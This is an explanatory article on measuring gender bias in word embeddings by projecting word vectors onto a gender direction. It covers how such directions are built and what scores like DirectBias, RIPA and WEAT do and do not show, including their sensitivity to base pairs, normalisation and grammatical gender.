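# Gender-Direction Projection in Word Embeddings: What It Measures and What It Leaves Undetermined

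## Word vectors, gender directions and the claim at issue

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm learns from the contexts in which the word appears. Words with similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, so a program can use them to detect that "couch" and "sofa" mean nearly the same thing. The vectors also reflect unintended associations. In a well-known embedding of news text, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", although the definition of a nurse does not mention gender. Researchers commonly score such an association by projecting the word's vector onto a "gender direction", and since 2019 they have argued over how much they can conclude from the score.

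### From text to vectors

Embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated it in the 1950s. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word might read about ongchoi sautéed with garlic, ongchoi over rice and ongchoi leaves with salty sauces. If they have seen spinach and chard in similar contexts, they will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

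The simplest vector for a word lists how often each other word appears within a few words of it. These vectors have tens of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero. The embeddings discussed here are much shorter, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers per word, and no single number has a clear meaning on its own. They are also static, meaning that each word has one vector regardless of the sentence. For example, "mouse" has the same vector in a text about rodents as in one about computers.

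SGNS (skip-gram with negative sampling) and GloVe are the two standard algorithms for learning static embeddings. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced negative sampling, and the word2vec software made it popular. SGNS moves a window along the text and pairs the word at the centre with each of its neighbours, such as "apricot" with "jam". For each of these genuine pairs, it also creates false pairs, such as "apricot" with "aardvark", by drawing noise words at random from the vocabulary, two to five of them when the corpus is large. Each word has one vector for when it is the centre word and another for when it is a context word. A simple classifier takes the dot product of the centre word's vector and the context word's vector and converts it into a probability that the pair is genuine. Training adjusts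 the vectors to raise the product for genuine pairs and lower it for false ones. The classifier is needed only for training. Its learned weights are the embedding, and users often keep only the centre-word vectors.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure aims at. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the product of a word vector w and a context vector c comes to

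w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Here k is the number of noise words per genuine pair. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the two words occur together to how often they would if they were independent. Real embeddings have too few dimensions to reproduce all these values, and SGNS gives less weight to errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones.

GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) works directly from counts of how often words occur together. The paper illustrates the idea with the words "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" is about a twelfth as likely. For "water", which is related to both, and "fashion", which is related to neither, the ratio is close to one. Since these ratios separate the two meanings better than the raw probabilities do, Pennington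 and colleagues wanted differences between vectors to express the ratios. Their algorithm adjusts the vectors, and a constant for each word, until w · c plus the two words' constants is close to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count, with less weight given to rare pairs.

Both algorithms therefore give a meaning to the difference between two word vectors. In the ideal case, where the vectors reproduce the corpus statistics exactly, subtracting one word's equation from another's leaves

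(he − she) · c = log [ P(c | he) / P(c | she) ]

where P(c | he) is the probability that the word c appears in the context of "he". The vector "he" minus "she" thus encodes, for every context word at once, how much more likely that word is near one pronoun than near the other. That is a good reason to suspect that a difference of this kind could stand for gender.

### Inner product, cosine and projection

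The product in these equations is the inner product, also called the dot product. To compute it, multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. It is large when both vectors have large values in the same places, and zero when they stand at right angles. It also grows with the length of the vectors, and frequent words tend to have longer ones, so a raw inner product mixes similarity with frequency. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

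cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two vectors runs from 1, when they point in the same direction, through 0 to −1, when they point in opposite directions. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin that uses Wikipedia counts for three context words, "pie", "data" and "computer", "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". Many researchers first scale every vector to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the inner product.

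Projection splits a vector into a part along a chosen direction and a part at right angles to it. If g is a vector of length 1, the component of a word vector w along g is the number w · g, and subtracting (w · g)g from w leaves the remainder at right angles to g. For example, in an invented three-dimensional embedding where g is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "nurse" is (−0.28, 0.96, 0), the component along g is −0.28 and the remainder is (0, 0.96, 0). The component gives the position of "nurse" along g but contains no information about the other two dimensions, where most of this vector's length lies.

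### The gender direction and the worry behind it

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the gender direction, a unit vector computed from the differences between paired words such as "she" and "he". A word's projection score is its component along that direction. This score is the usual measure of a word's gender association, and positive values here mean male.

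The measure mattered because programmers were building embeddings into other software as a source of word meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed to web search and the parsing of CVs, and Mikolov and colleagues had already listed machine translation among the applications of word vectors. An association in the embedding might therefore affect the software's output. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory held 127 student pages that differed only in the names. If the embedding places computing terms nearer to male names, a search engine that uses it to judge relevance will tend to put John's page above Mary's. Jurafsky and Martin describe a similar risk in hiring, where a search for programmers or doctors might rank documents containing women's names lower. Both cases are hypothetical and don't show that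 any deployed system behaved this way.

Some gender associations are harmless, and an embedding would be worse without them. "Brother", "queen" and "businesswoman" are gender-specific words because gender is part of their definitions, so a projection score far from zero is correct for them. Bolukbasi and colleagues call all other words gender-neutral. This label depends only on definition, so "nurse" and "flight attendant" are gender-neutral words even if they are strongly stereotyped. A projection score far from zero suggests bias only for gender-neutral words.

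Two words can be associated in text in different ways. They have a first-order association if they typically occur near each other, as "wrote" and "book" do. They have a second-order association if they occur in similar contexts, as "wrote" and "said" do, whether or not they ever appear together. A word can have a first-order association with one gender and a second-order association with the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers omit what they expect readers to assume. Counting these pairs would make "nurse" a male word, but its vector lies on the female side, which Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute to the second-order nature of embedding methods.

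The projection score compares the vector of "nurse" with the vectors of "he" and "she", and each vector is a condensed record of the contexts in which its word appears. According to a footnote in *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018), a vector represents a word's co-occurrences, which are first-order, so the similarity of two vectors reflects shared contexts, which is a second-order relation. In principle, a word could therefore score as strongly female even if the training text never placed it beside "she". Levy and Goldberg call it intuitive that words with similar contexts should get similar vectors under SGNS, but they say they know of no formal proof.

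### What "does not determine" can mean

By 2019 researchers had published methods for "debiasing" an embedding by altering the vectors or the training so that gender-neutral words score close to zero on the gender direction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) objected that such methods mostly hide the bias. They wrote that the direction can "measure the gender-association of a word, but does not determine it". They called the measure "a great indicator of bias" but thought others had mistaken the indicator for the bias itself. Even when a word's score is accurate, changing the score does not by itself remove the bias.

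However, "determine" is ambiguous between at least three claims, and each would need different evidence to show that it is true.

The narrowest claim is that the association is also present in parts of the vectors outside the projection. Gonen and Goldberg reason that removing one component changes how words relate to "he" and "she" but leaves most similarities between other words nearly unchanged. In the invented embedding, "receptionist" has the vector (−0.28, 0.768, 0.576) and "captain" has (0.28, 0, −0.96). The cosine of "nurse" with "receptionist" is 0.82 and with "captain" −0.08. Setting the first coordinate of all three words to zero gives each a projection score of exactly zero and changes the two cosines to 0.80 and 0. "Nurse" is still a neighbour of "receptionist", so anyone who knows that receptionists are stereotypically female can still guess which side "nurse" used to be on.

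The toy example proves only that such a result is possible. Gonen and Goldberg's experiments address whether real embeddings behave the same way by looking for gender in the vectors of two embeddings after debiasing. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described associations among gender-neutral words that arise from gender, such as "receptionist" lying much closer to "softball" than to "football", and had named them indirect bias. They also warned that two words with the same gender association may be close for unrelated reasons, which complicates the interpretation of any such evidence. For example, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would be close even in a world without stereotypes.

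"Determine" can also mean "cause", and in that sense the claim is that the score does not identify what in the text or the training produced the association. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) ask whether the source is biased training data, the embedding model itself or noise. A score of −0.28 is compatible with any of the three. Even if the source is the text, the score does not show how the text produced the association. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) points out that SGNS and GloVe capture associations of second order and higher, so an analyst who has only the vectors cannot know whether a bias comes from words that occur together.

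Gonen and Goldberg attribute the bias to real-world stereotypes that the algorithm learned from its corpus. This is plausible, but their experiments start from finished vectors and don't trace the bias back to particular texts. Evidence about causes has to involve the training corpus. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), for example, estimates how removing a small set of documents from the corpus would change an embedding's measured bias.

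The remaining claim is that the score does not determine what a system built on the vectors will do. Gonen and Goldberg care more about this than about the geometry. They dismiss stereotyped analogies as "party tricks" and worry instead about a résumé classifier that learns from biased past decisions and comes to favour men through stereotyped cues, even though it has no access to gender as such. They argue that debiased vectors would still leave it ample opportunity to do so. That does not mean it will, since the cues might be useless for its task or further training might change the vectors. The classifier might also learn from its own training data a bias that the embedding never had, in which case a projection score of zero would be no protection.

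Settling such questions requires measuring how systems behave and comparing the results with the scores. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compares an association test on the vectors with two fairness measures on the output of finished systems, across several tasks and languages. The problem persists beyond static embeddings, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) re-examines the gap between association scores and decisions.

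## Building a gender direction and scoring a word

To compute a projection score, the analyst chooses base pairs, subtracts the female word's vector from the male word's within each pair, combines the differences into one unit vector g, and scores each remaining word by its vector's component along g. Nearly every step involves a choice that can change the score.

### Choosing base pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with the Google News embedding, a word2vec table with 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases. They cut it down to 26,377 frequent lower-case terms, scaled every vector to length 1 and proposed ten base pairs. To check the pairs, they asked US crowd workers for words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". From each list they kept the 50 female and 50 male words that workers suggested most often.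 They counted how often a word's vector lay closer to the pair member of the same gender, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Base pair | Correct on definitional words | Correct on stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 92% | 89% |
| her, his | 84% | 87% |
| woman, man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |
| herself, himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% |
| mother, father | 91% | 85% |
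| gal, guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl, boy | 90% | 86% |
| female, male | 84% | 75% |

All ten pairs classify words much more accurately than chance, but they don't capture quite the same thing. "Mary" and "John" do well on stereotyped words but have the lowest accuracy on words that are gendered by definition. "Female" and "male" have the lowest accuracy on stereotyped words, even though they name the two categories. When Bolukbasi and colleagues needed a single pair, they used "she" and "he" because both words are frequent and have few other senses. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected the word lists used in earlier bias studies in *Bad Seeds* and noted that little guidance exists for selecting them.

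### From ten differences to one direction

The difference between the two word vectors in a gender pair varies from pair to pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a caricature in which it would not. If "grandmother" were "wise" plus "gal" and "grandfather" were "wise" plus "guy", subtracting one from the other would leave the same vector as subtracting "guy" from "gal". They give three reasons why real differences are not parallel. First, many words have other senses. "Man" is also an exclamation, a verb and a word for people in general, and legislators can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one. Second, different pairs carry different biases, so the contrast between "mother" and "father" may include ideas about parenting that the contrast between "she" and "he" does not. Third, word counts in any finite corpus are partly random.

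The simplest response is to accept these quirks and use one well-chosen pair, so that g is the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", divided by the length of that difference. An analyst who prefers several pairs can subtract the average of the female vectors from the average of the male vectors. This gives the same result as averaging the pair differences, so it doesn't matter which male word is paired with which female word.

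Bolukbasi and colleagues instead used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They centre each pair on its own midpoint, so a pair with difference d contributes the two vectors d/2 and −d/2. For ten differences d₁ to d₁₀, the top principal component is the unit vector v that maximises

(v · d₁)² + (v · d₂)² + … + (v · d₁₀)²

The centring is easy to get wrong in code. Standard PCA routines begin by subtracting the mean of their input, so passing them the ten differences removes the average difference, which is most of what the analyst is looking for. Passing both halves of each pair avoids this problem, because the halves cancel and the mean is already zero. v and −v give the same sum, so the analyst also has to choose the sign that makes male words score higher.

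In the Google News embedding, the top component accounted for most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than any other component. For comparison, Bolukbasi and colleagues drew ten random vectors 1,000 times and found that the variance explained declined only gradually from one component to the next. This is decent evidence that the pairs share a direction. The result depends on correct pairing. When van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, shuffled the words among the pairs, the top component usually explained less of the variance.

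The average and the top component can point in very different directions, because PCA squares each term and so gives more weight to long or unusual differences. Suppose the only two pairs have differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), which lies along the only axis where the two differences have the same sign. But the sum of squares is 2 along the first axis and 8 along the second, so the top component is (0, 1), at right angles to the average. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of this form to prove that a PCA-based score can be zero for a strongly gendered word and maximal for a neutral one.

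Schröder and colleagues also found this problem in practice with BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Among 25 gender pairs, the individual differences correlated only weakly, and the top component mostly reflected two outlying pairs. Removing those two made the top component represent the other 23 better. They recommend checking the combined direction before using it, by computing the cosine between it and each pair's difference.

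Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, built a gender direction without using pairs of opposite words. Many of the words with extreme gender scores in their GloVe embedding of Wikipedia were first names, so they took the ten most common male and ten most common female names, leaving out ambiguous ones such as "Hope", and subtracted one group's average vector from the other's. Pairing names at random and applying PCA had also worked, but they considered it imprecise because "John" has no particular female opposite. The names-based direction has a cosine of 0.809 with the direction from ordinary word pairs, which is an angle of 36 degrees. The two directions are similar, but different enough that some words will change rank.

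Names are most useful where a language has no suitable word pairs. Dev and Phillips also used them to build directions for ethnicity and age. Because names reflect these other traits, they can distort a measure of gender. If the male names were older or less ethnically varied than the female names, g would include those differences. Where contrasting words alone give a poor direction, adding people's ratings of words can help. Erk and Apidianaki (2024) combined the two in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* and got markedly better predictions of properties such as size, danger and formality.

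### Scores for words and for sets of words

Once g is fixed, the score of a word w is its scalar projection:

w · g = |w| cos(w, g)

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations in the Google News embedding onto the difference between "she" and "he". They excluded words such as "businesswoman", whose spelling shows the gender. The occupations furthest toward "she" were "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist", "librarian" and "socialite", with "hairdresser" and "nanny" close behind. Those furthest toward "he" were "maestro", "skipper", "protege", "philosopher" and "captain", with "architect" and "boss" also in the top twelve.

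To summarise a whole set N of gender-neutral words in one number, they defined

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

where the sum runs over the words in N and |N| is their number. The absolute value prevents male and female words from cancelling out. The parameter c sets the strictness. With c = 1, DirectBias is the average size of the cosines. With c = 0, any word with a non-zero component counts as 1, however small the component, so practically every untreated embedding gets the maximum. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this setting for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. A value of c above 1 plays down small cosines: at c = 2, a cosine of 0.1 contributes only 0.01.

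For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, DirectBias with c = 1 is 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. As a baseline, vectors pointing in random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.046, so the occupations are well above chance, but by less than a factor of two. This baseline is rough because real word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions. An average of 0.08 can also include a few words with much larger scores.

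Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA), which is the same scalar projection w · g, with g again the top principal component of the pair differences, but computed on the learned vectors without scaling them to length 1. RIPA therefore ranges from −|w| to |w|, while a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. In their Wikipedia embedding, "nurse" scores −1.047 when averaged over ten base pairs.

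The attraction of RIPA is that it keeps the link between vector differences and the corpus. For a single base pair and ideal SGNS vectors,

RIPA(w) = K log [ P(w | he) / P(w | she) ]

where K depends on the base pair but not on w. A score of zero then means that w is equally likely to appear near either pronoun. K gets smaller as the two base words become less related, which keeps RIPA from reporting a strong association merely because the base words are far apart. Real embeddings satisfy the equation only approximately.

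The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, uses sets of words and no explicit direction. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced it. The test needs two sets of attribute words, here male words A and female words B, and two sets of target words, X and Y. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* gives "math", "algebra", "geometry" and "calculus" as one target set and "poetry", "literature", "symphony" and "sculpture" as the other. Each target word gets the score

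s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = [ average of s over X − average of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A positive d means X is more strongly associated with the male words than Y is. To get a p-value, the analyst repeatedly splits the target words at random into two new sets and counts how often the difference exceeds the original.

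Although no g appears in these formulas, WEAT contains one. Schröder and colleagues show that

s(w, A, B) = |a − b| cos(w, a − b)

where a is the average of the male vectors after scaling each to length 1, and b is the same average for the female vectors. A word's WEAT score is thus its cosine with an averaged gender direction, times a constant. Within one embedding, the constant has no effect on the ranking. Between embeddings it matters a lot. With 25 gender pairs, Schröder and colleagues measured it at 0.198 in one language model (distilroberta-base) and 1.123 in another (bert-large-uncased), so the same WEAT word score can be near the maximum in one model and modest in another.

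This constant cancels in the effect size d, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and d always lies between −2 and 2. But d measures how cleanly the two target sets separate and is a poor measure of how large the associations are. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that if each target set contains a single word, d is either 2 or −2, however small the difference. These limits assume a standard deviation that divides by the number of words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less and makes the single-word result about ±1.41. An effect size of zero is also weak evidence of neutrality. If the mathematics words and the arts words lean male to the same degree on average, d is zero, but DirectBias would still register all of those words.

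### Whether to normalise

Normalising vectors, or scaling them to length 1, can reverse a ranking. For example, if g = (1, 0) and two words have the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 2.4), their inner products with g are 0.6 and 0.9, so the second word scores as more male. The first vector already has length 1, so its cosine with g is also 0.60. The second has length 2.56, which reduces its score to a cosine of 0.35, so the first word now scores as more male. Both rankings are correct because the second word has the larger component along g, but that component makes up a smaller share of its vector.

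The main argument for normalising is that, without it, a common word with a long vector can get a high score even though most of that vector has nothing to do with gender. Dev and Phillips noticed that some words with extreme inner products had no reasonable connection to gender, and suggested that these "false positives" may have long vectors. Cosines also share a fixed range, which makes them easier to compare.

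Ethayarajh and colleagues object that a vector's length can contain important information. Without the lengths, one cannot recover the corpus statistics, so a normalised score no longer corresponds to the log ratio that makes RIPA interpretable. Dev and Phillips also recommend against normalising, despite the false positives, because they regard length as a sign of how reliable a word's vector is.

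Dividing w by its own length changes the size of its score but never the sign, so a word that leans female still leans female. Scaling "he" and "she" to length 1 before subtracting them has a larger effect, because it changes g itself. Suppose a word of length 1 has an inner product of 1 with both pronouns, and the vectors for "he" and "she" have lengths 2 and 1.6. The plain difference gives this word a score of zero. The cosines are 0.5 and 0.625, so WEAT would score it as female by 0.125. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, for ideal SGNS vectors, WEAT scores such a word as neutral only if the two attribute words are equally frequent. They add that the problem often goes unnoticed for gender, since "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" have roughly similar frequencies in most corpora.

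Raw vectors are better for comparing an embedding with its training text, while cosines suit analysts who want to know how much of a word's direction is gendered or whose software already compares words by cosine. In either case, it is worth computing both and being cautious about any word whose rank differs sharply between them.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In English, a large score for a gender-neutral word is a reason to suspect a stereotype, but in Italian or Spanish it may reflect grammatical gender. These languages assign a gender to every noun, including nouns for objects, and the choice is mostly arbitrary. For example, the word for "flower" is masculine in Italian (*fiore*) and feminine in German (*Blume*). Articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun, so the Italian masculine noun *viaggio* ("journey") appears near *lungo* ("long"), while the feminine *gita* ("trip")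 appears near *lunga*. An embedding algorithm that learns from contexts will encode this difference in the nouns' vectors.

Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, compared scores in English and Italian Wikipedia embeddings. On the English direction, "he" minus "she", "manager" scored 0.06 and "nurse" −0.10. On the Italian direction, *lui* minus *lei*, the masculine word for "century" scored 0.073 and the feminine word for "soup" −0.079. Soup has little or no gender stereotype, so grammar alone can apparently produce scores about as large as those for stereotyped English occupations.

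Grammatical gender also affects how similar nouns are to each other. Gonen and colleagues used 529 pairs of inanimate nouns to compare pairs with the same gender to pairs with different genders. In Italian, the average cosine was 0.442 for the same gender and 0.385 for different genders, a gap of 0.057. The gap for the English translations was only 0.009. In German the gap was 0.076, against 0.043 in English, so a good part of the German gap came from the nouns' meanings. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) likewise found that grammatical associations were larger than stereotypical ones.

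One way to reduce the effect of grammatical gender on word vectors is to change the training. Gonen and colleagues replaced the context words with their dictionary forms, or put them all in the same gender, without changing the words being embedded. Dictionary forms worked better for German and a single gender worked better for Italian, but both methods needed careful adjustment to the language. An analyst who has only the finished vectors can try to estimate the grammatical gender component and subtract it.

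Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, did this for Spanish and French. They first computed an ordinary gender direction by PCA from pairs such as *hombre* ("man") and *mujer* ("woman"). For grammar they collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. Most of these have no partner in the other gender, so instead of pair differences they used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups relative to the spread within each. It predicted the gender of held-out nouns with an accuracy of 0.92 in Spanish and 0.83 in French. The cosine between the two directions was 0.389. To obtain a purely semantic direction, they removed the overlap:

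semantic direction = g − (g · h)h

where g is the ordinary gender direction and h the grammatical one. The result is slightly shorter than 1, so it needs rescaling before it can serve as a unit vector. The subtraction assigns the whole overlap to grammar. That is a strong assumption, because *mujer* is feminine in both grammar and meaning, and some real semantic gender may disappear as well.

When Zhou and colleagues plotted Spanish words on the two directions, most nouns for objects lay near zero on the semantic direction. The masculine and feminine forms of occupations lay on opposite sides, as they should, so a score far from zero for *enfermera* ("female nurse") is not evidence of bias. Zhou and colleagues instead look for asymmetry by comparing how far the masculine form lies on the male side with how far the feminine form lies on the female side. In Spanish, the feminine forms lay farther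 from zero.

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, extended the approach to contextual embeddings, such as BERT's. They assembled 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns for inanimate things, with equal numbers of each gender. They put each noun into ten bland template sentences, which described it as mentioned or observed, and also collected natural sentences from Wikipedia. They took the vectors from two multilingual models and one model specific to each language. They then estimated the grammatical direction using the difference between the masculine and feminine averages, LDA, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two groups by the widest possible margin.

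A good grammatical direction should, once removed, close the gender gap among inanimate nouns but leave the gap between the two forms of an occupation, such as *actor* and *actriz*. Xiao and Li scored the share of the noun gap that disappeared and the share of the occupation gap that remained, using 100 occupation pairs per language, and combined the two in a harmonic mean. Averaged over all settings, the results were:

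| Method | Noun gap removed | Occupation gap kept | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Linear SVM | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

The simplest method clearly performed best. LDA kept more of the occupation gap than the other methods, but probably only because it removed so little overall. Some of the printed formulas measure the gaps along the direction that the procedure has just removed, where they must be zero. The numbers make sense only if Xiao and Li measured the gaps along a separate semantic direction, as their definition of the noun score indicates.

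They also conclude that template sentences give a better direction than natural text, but their results only partly support this. With the difference of averages and unweighted nouns, templates removed slightly more of the noun gap in all six combinations of language and model, for example 0.980 against 0.966 in the Spanish model BETO. But natural sentences scored better on the harmonic mean in three of the six. Giving less weight to nouns with strong semantic associations rarely helped. Spanish and French are also closely related, and each has two genders. German has three, and separating three groups generally takes two directions.

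## Checking what the score tracks

Every word in an embedding has a projection score, including words like "speed" that have no obvious link to gender, so a score by itself isn't evidence of anything. Before explaining a score, an analyst needs to know whether such scores track people's gender associations and what else can change them. Across large groups of occupations, scores track stereotypes reasonably well. For a single word, however, using a different base pair can reverse the score's sign, and the frequencies of "he" and "she" in the training text can shift the score even when there is no real association.

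### Agreement with people and with employment figures

Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten US crowd workers rate each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. They compared the ratings with the occupations' projections onto the difference between "she" and "he" in the Google News embedding. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.51. This leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ranks unexplained, though they call the correlation strong.

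They also projected the occupations in a GloVe embedding of web text, and the scores in the two embeddings had a Spearman correlation of 0.81. The scores are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one corpus or algorithm. Both embeddings could still share a distortion, and word frequency is a plausible cause.

Caliskan and colleagues compared GloVe vectors, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, with US labour statistics. For each of 50 occupations, they took the average cosine with a set of female words minus the average cosine with a set of male words, and divided by the standard deviation of all those cosines. This score had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015. They did the same for first names that both men and women use, and the correlation with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census was 0.84. They suggest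 that this correlation was lower because the name data were older.

*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) found a looser fit in the Google News embedding. Its score was how much closer each occupation lay to the average vector of one gender's words than to that of the other. The percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 explained half the variation in this score (r² = 0.499, a correlation of about 0.71). Occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero. Garg and colleagues also analysed embeddings of American texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990. The relationship was statistically significant in every decade, but they reported only that r² was at least 0.123. In these texts, occupations with equal numbers of men and women consistently lay closer to the male words.

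The scores seem to reflect stereotypes as well as employment. For a smaller set of occupations, Garg and colleagues compared their scores with Bolukbasi and colleagues' crowd ratings. The ratings explained 65.5% of the variation in the scores, and employment shares explained 45.2%. When an occupation's score was more female than its workforce would predict, people also tended to rate it as more female than its workforce would predict. The correlation between these two residuals was 0.811.

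The same crowd ratings gave a correlation of 0.51 in one study and about 0.81 in the other. Garg and colleagues used only occupations with census data, several gendered words instead of a single pair, and a linear correlation instead of a rank correlation. Any of these differences might have affected the result, so it would be a mistake to quote either number as the accuracy of projection scores in general.

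Occupations may also be an easy case. For 230 adjectives that people had rated for gender in 1977 and 1990, the guaranteed minimum r² was only 0.095, a correlation of about 0.3. Garg and colleagues caution against reading much into the rank of an individual word. For example, "hysterical" has a stronger female association than "emotional" in the Google News embedding, although their historical embeddings suggest that "hysterical" had lost most of its association with women by 1990.

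### Changing the base pair

If a score reflects a stereotype, it shouldn't matter much whether the analyst computes it from "she" and "he" or from "woman" and "man". Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested this on 320 professions in the Google News embedding. They used each of the ten base pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues separately to label every profession male or female. They then measured agreement between the pairs' labels with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

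Kappa was 0.45 for the difference of cosines and 0.42 for RIPA, the version that leaves vectors at their learned length. Only about a quarter of the professions had scores with the same sign for all ten pairs. "Surgeon" has a male RIPA score with "she" and "he" but a female one with "woman" and "man". In about two thirds of cases, changing the base pair also moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores in the whole vocabulary, so the disagreement was not limited to small changes near zero, which could be harmless.

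The reversals occur even though the pairs have something in common. The vector differences between the two words of each pair have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, compared with 0.00 for differences between random words. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so two pairs can still give the same word scores of opposite sign. For example, if one pair gives the direction (1, 0) and another gives (0.5, 0.87), a word with the vector (0.1, −0.2) scores 0.10 on the first and −0.12 on the second.

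To find out which pairs work best, Zhang and colleagues used two lists of words with known labels. One has 26 animal names that are male or female by definition, such as "rooster" and "hen". The other has 58 words for personality traits, based on a 1974 psychological inventory of traits considered desirable in men or in women. They also checked whether capitalising the base words changed the signs of the professions' scores. The table gives kappa for the difference of cosines.

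| Base pair | Agreement with capitalised pair | Correct gender of animals | Expected gender of traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| she, he | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| her, his | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| woman, man | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| mary, john | 0.32 | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| herself, himself | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| daughter, son | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| mother, father | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| gal, guy | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
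| girl, boy | 0.49 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| female, male | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

"She" and "he" do well in all three columns, which supports the common practice of using them when only one pair can be used. Even so, they classify 20 of the 26 animals correctly (a kappa of 0.54). The trait results are harder to judge because stereotypes may have changed since 1974, so a low kappa could partly reflect an outdated list.

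The form of the scored word also matters. With "she" and "he", the difference of cosines scores "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female. Across 230 professions and the ten pairs, the average kappa for agreement between singular and plural forms was 0.46. A profession's stereotype is unlikely to depend on whether its name is singular or plural.

Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the base pair "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" changed the sign of the RIPA score for 91 of the 320 professions. Ethayarajh and colleagues had argued that RIPA is robust to the choice of pair and that this replacement would make a negligible difference. With the base pair held fixed, RIPA and the difference of cosines agreed on sign with a kappa of 0.83, so the pair mattered more than the formula. These tests used one pair at a time. A direction that combines ten pairs should be more stable than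 one based on any single pair, but it will still depend on which ten the analyst picks.

### The "computer programmer" analogy

The best-known evidence of gender bias in embeddings is the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". Zhang and colleagues contend that gender bias is not the reason for it. The usual method subtracts "man" from "computer programmer", adds "woman", and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result, excluding the three input words. If all vectors have length 1, this is the word w that maximises

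w · computer programmer + w · (woman − man)

The first term is the word's similarity to "computer programmer", and the second is a gender score, where positive means female. In the Google News embedding, "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words. The difference between their vectors is short, so the similarity term tends to outweigh the gender score. "Homemaker" and "computer programmer" have a cosine of 0.50. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this similarity is noise, because both terms are uncommon in the corpus and have no obvious linguistic relationship.

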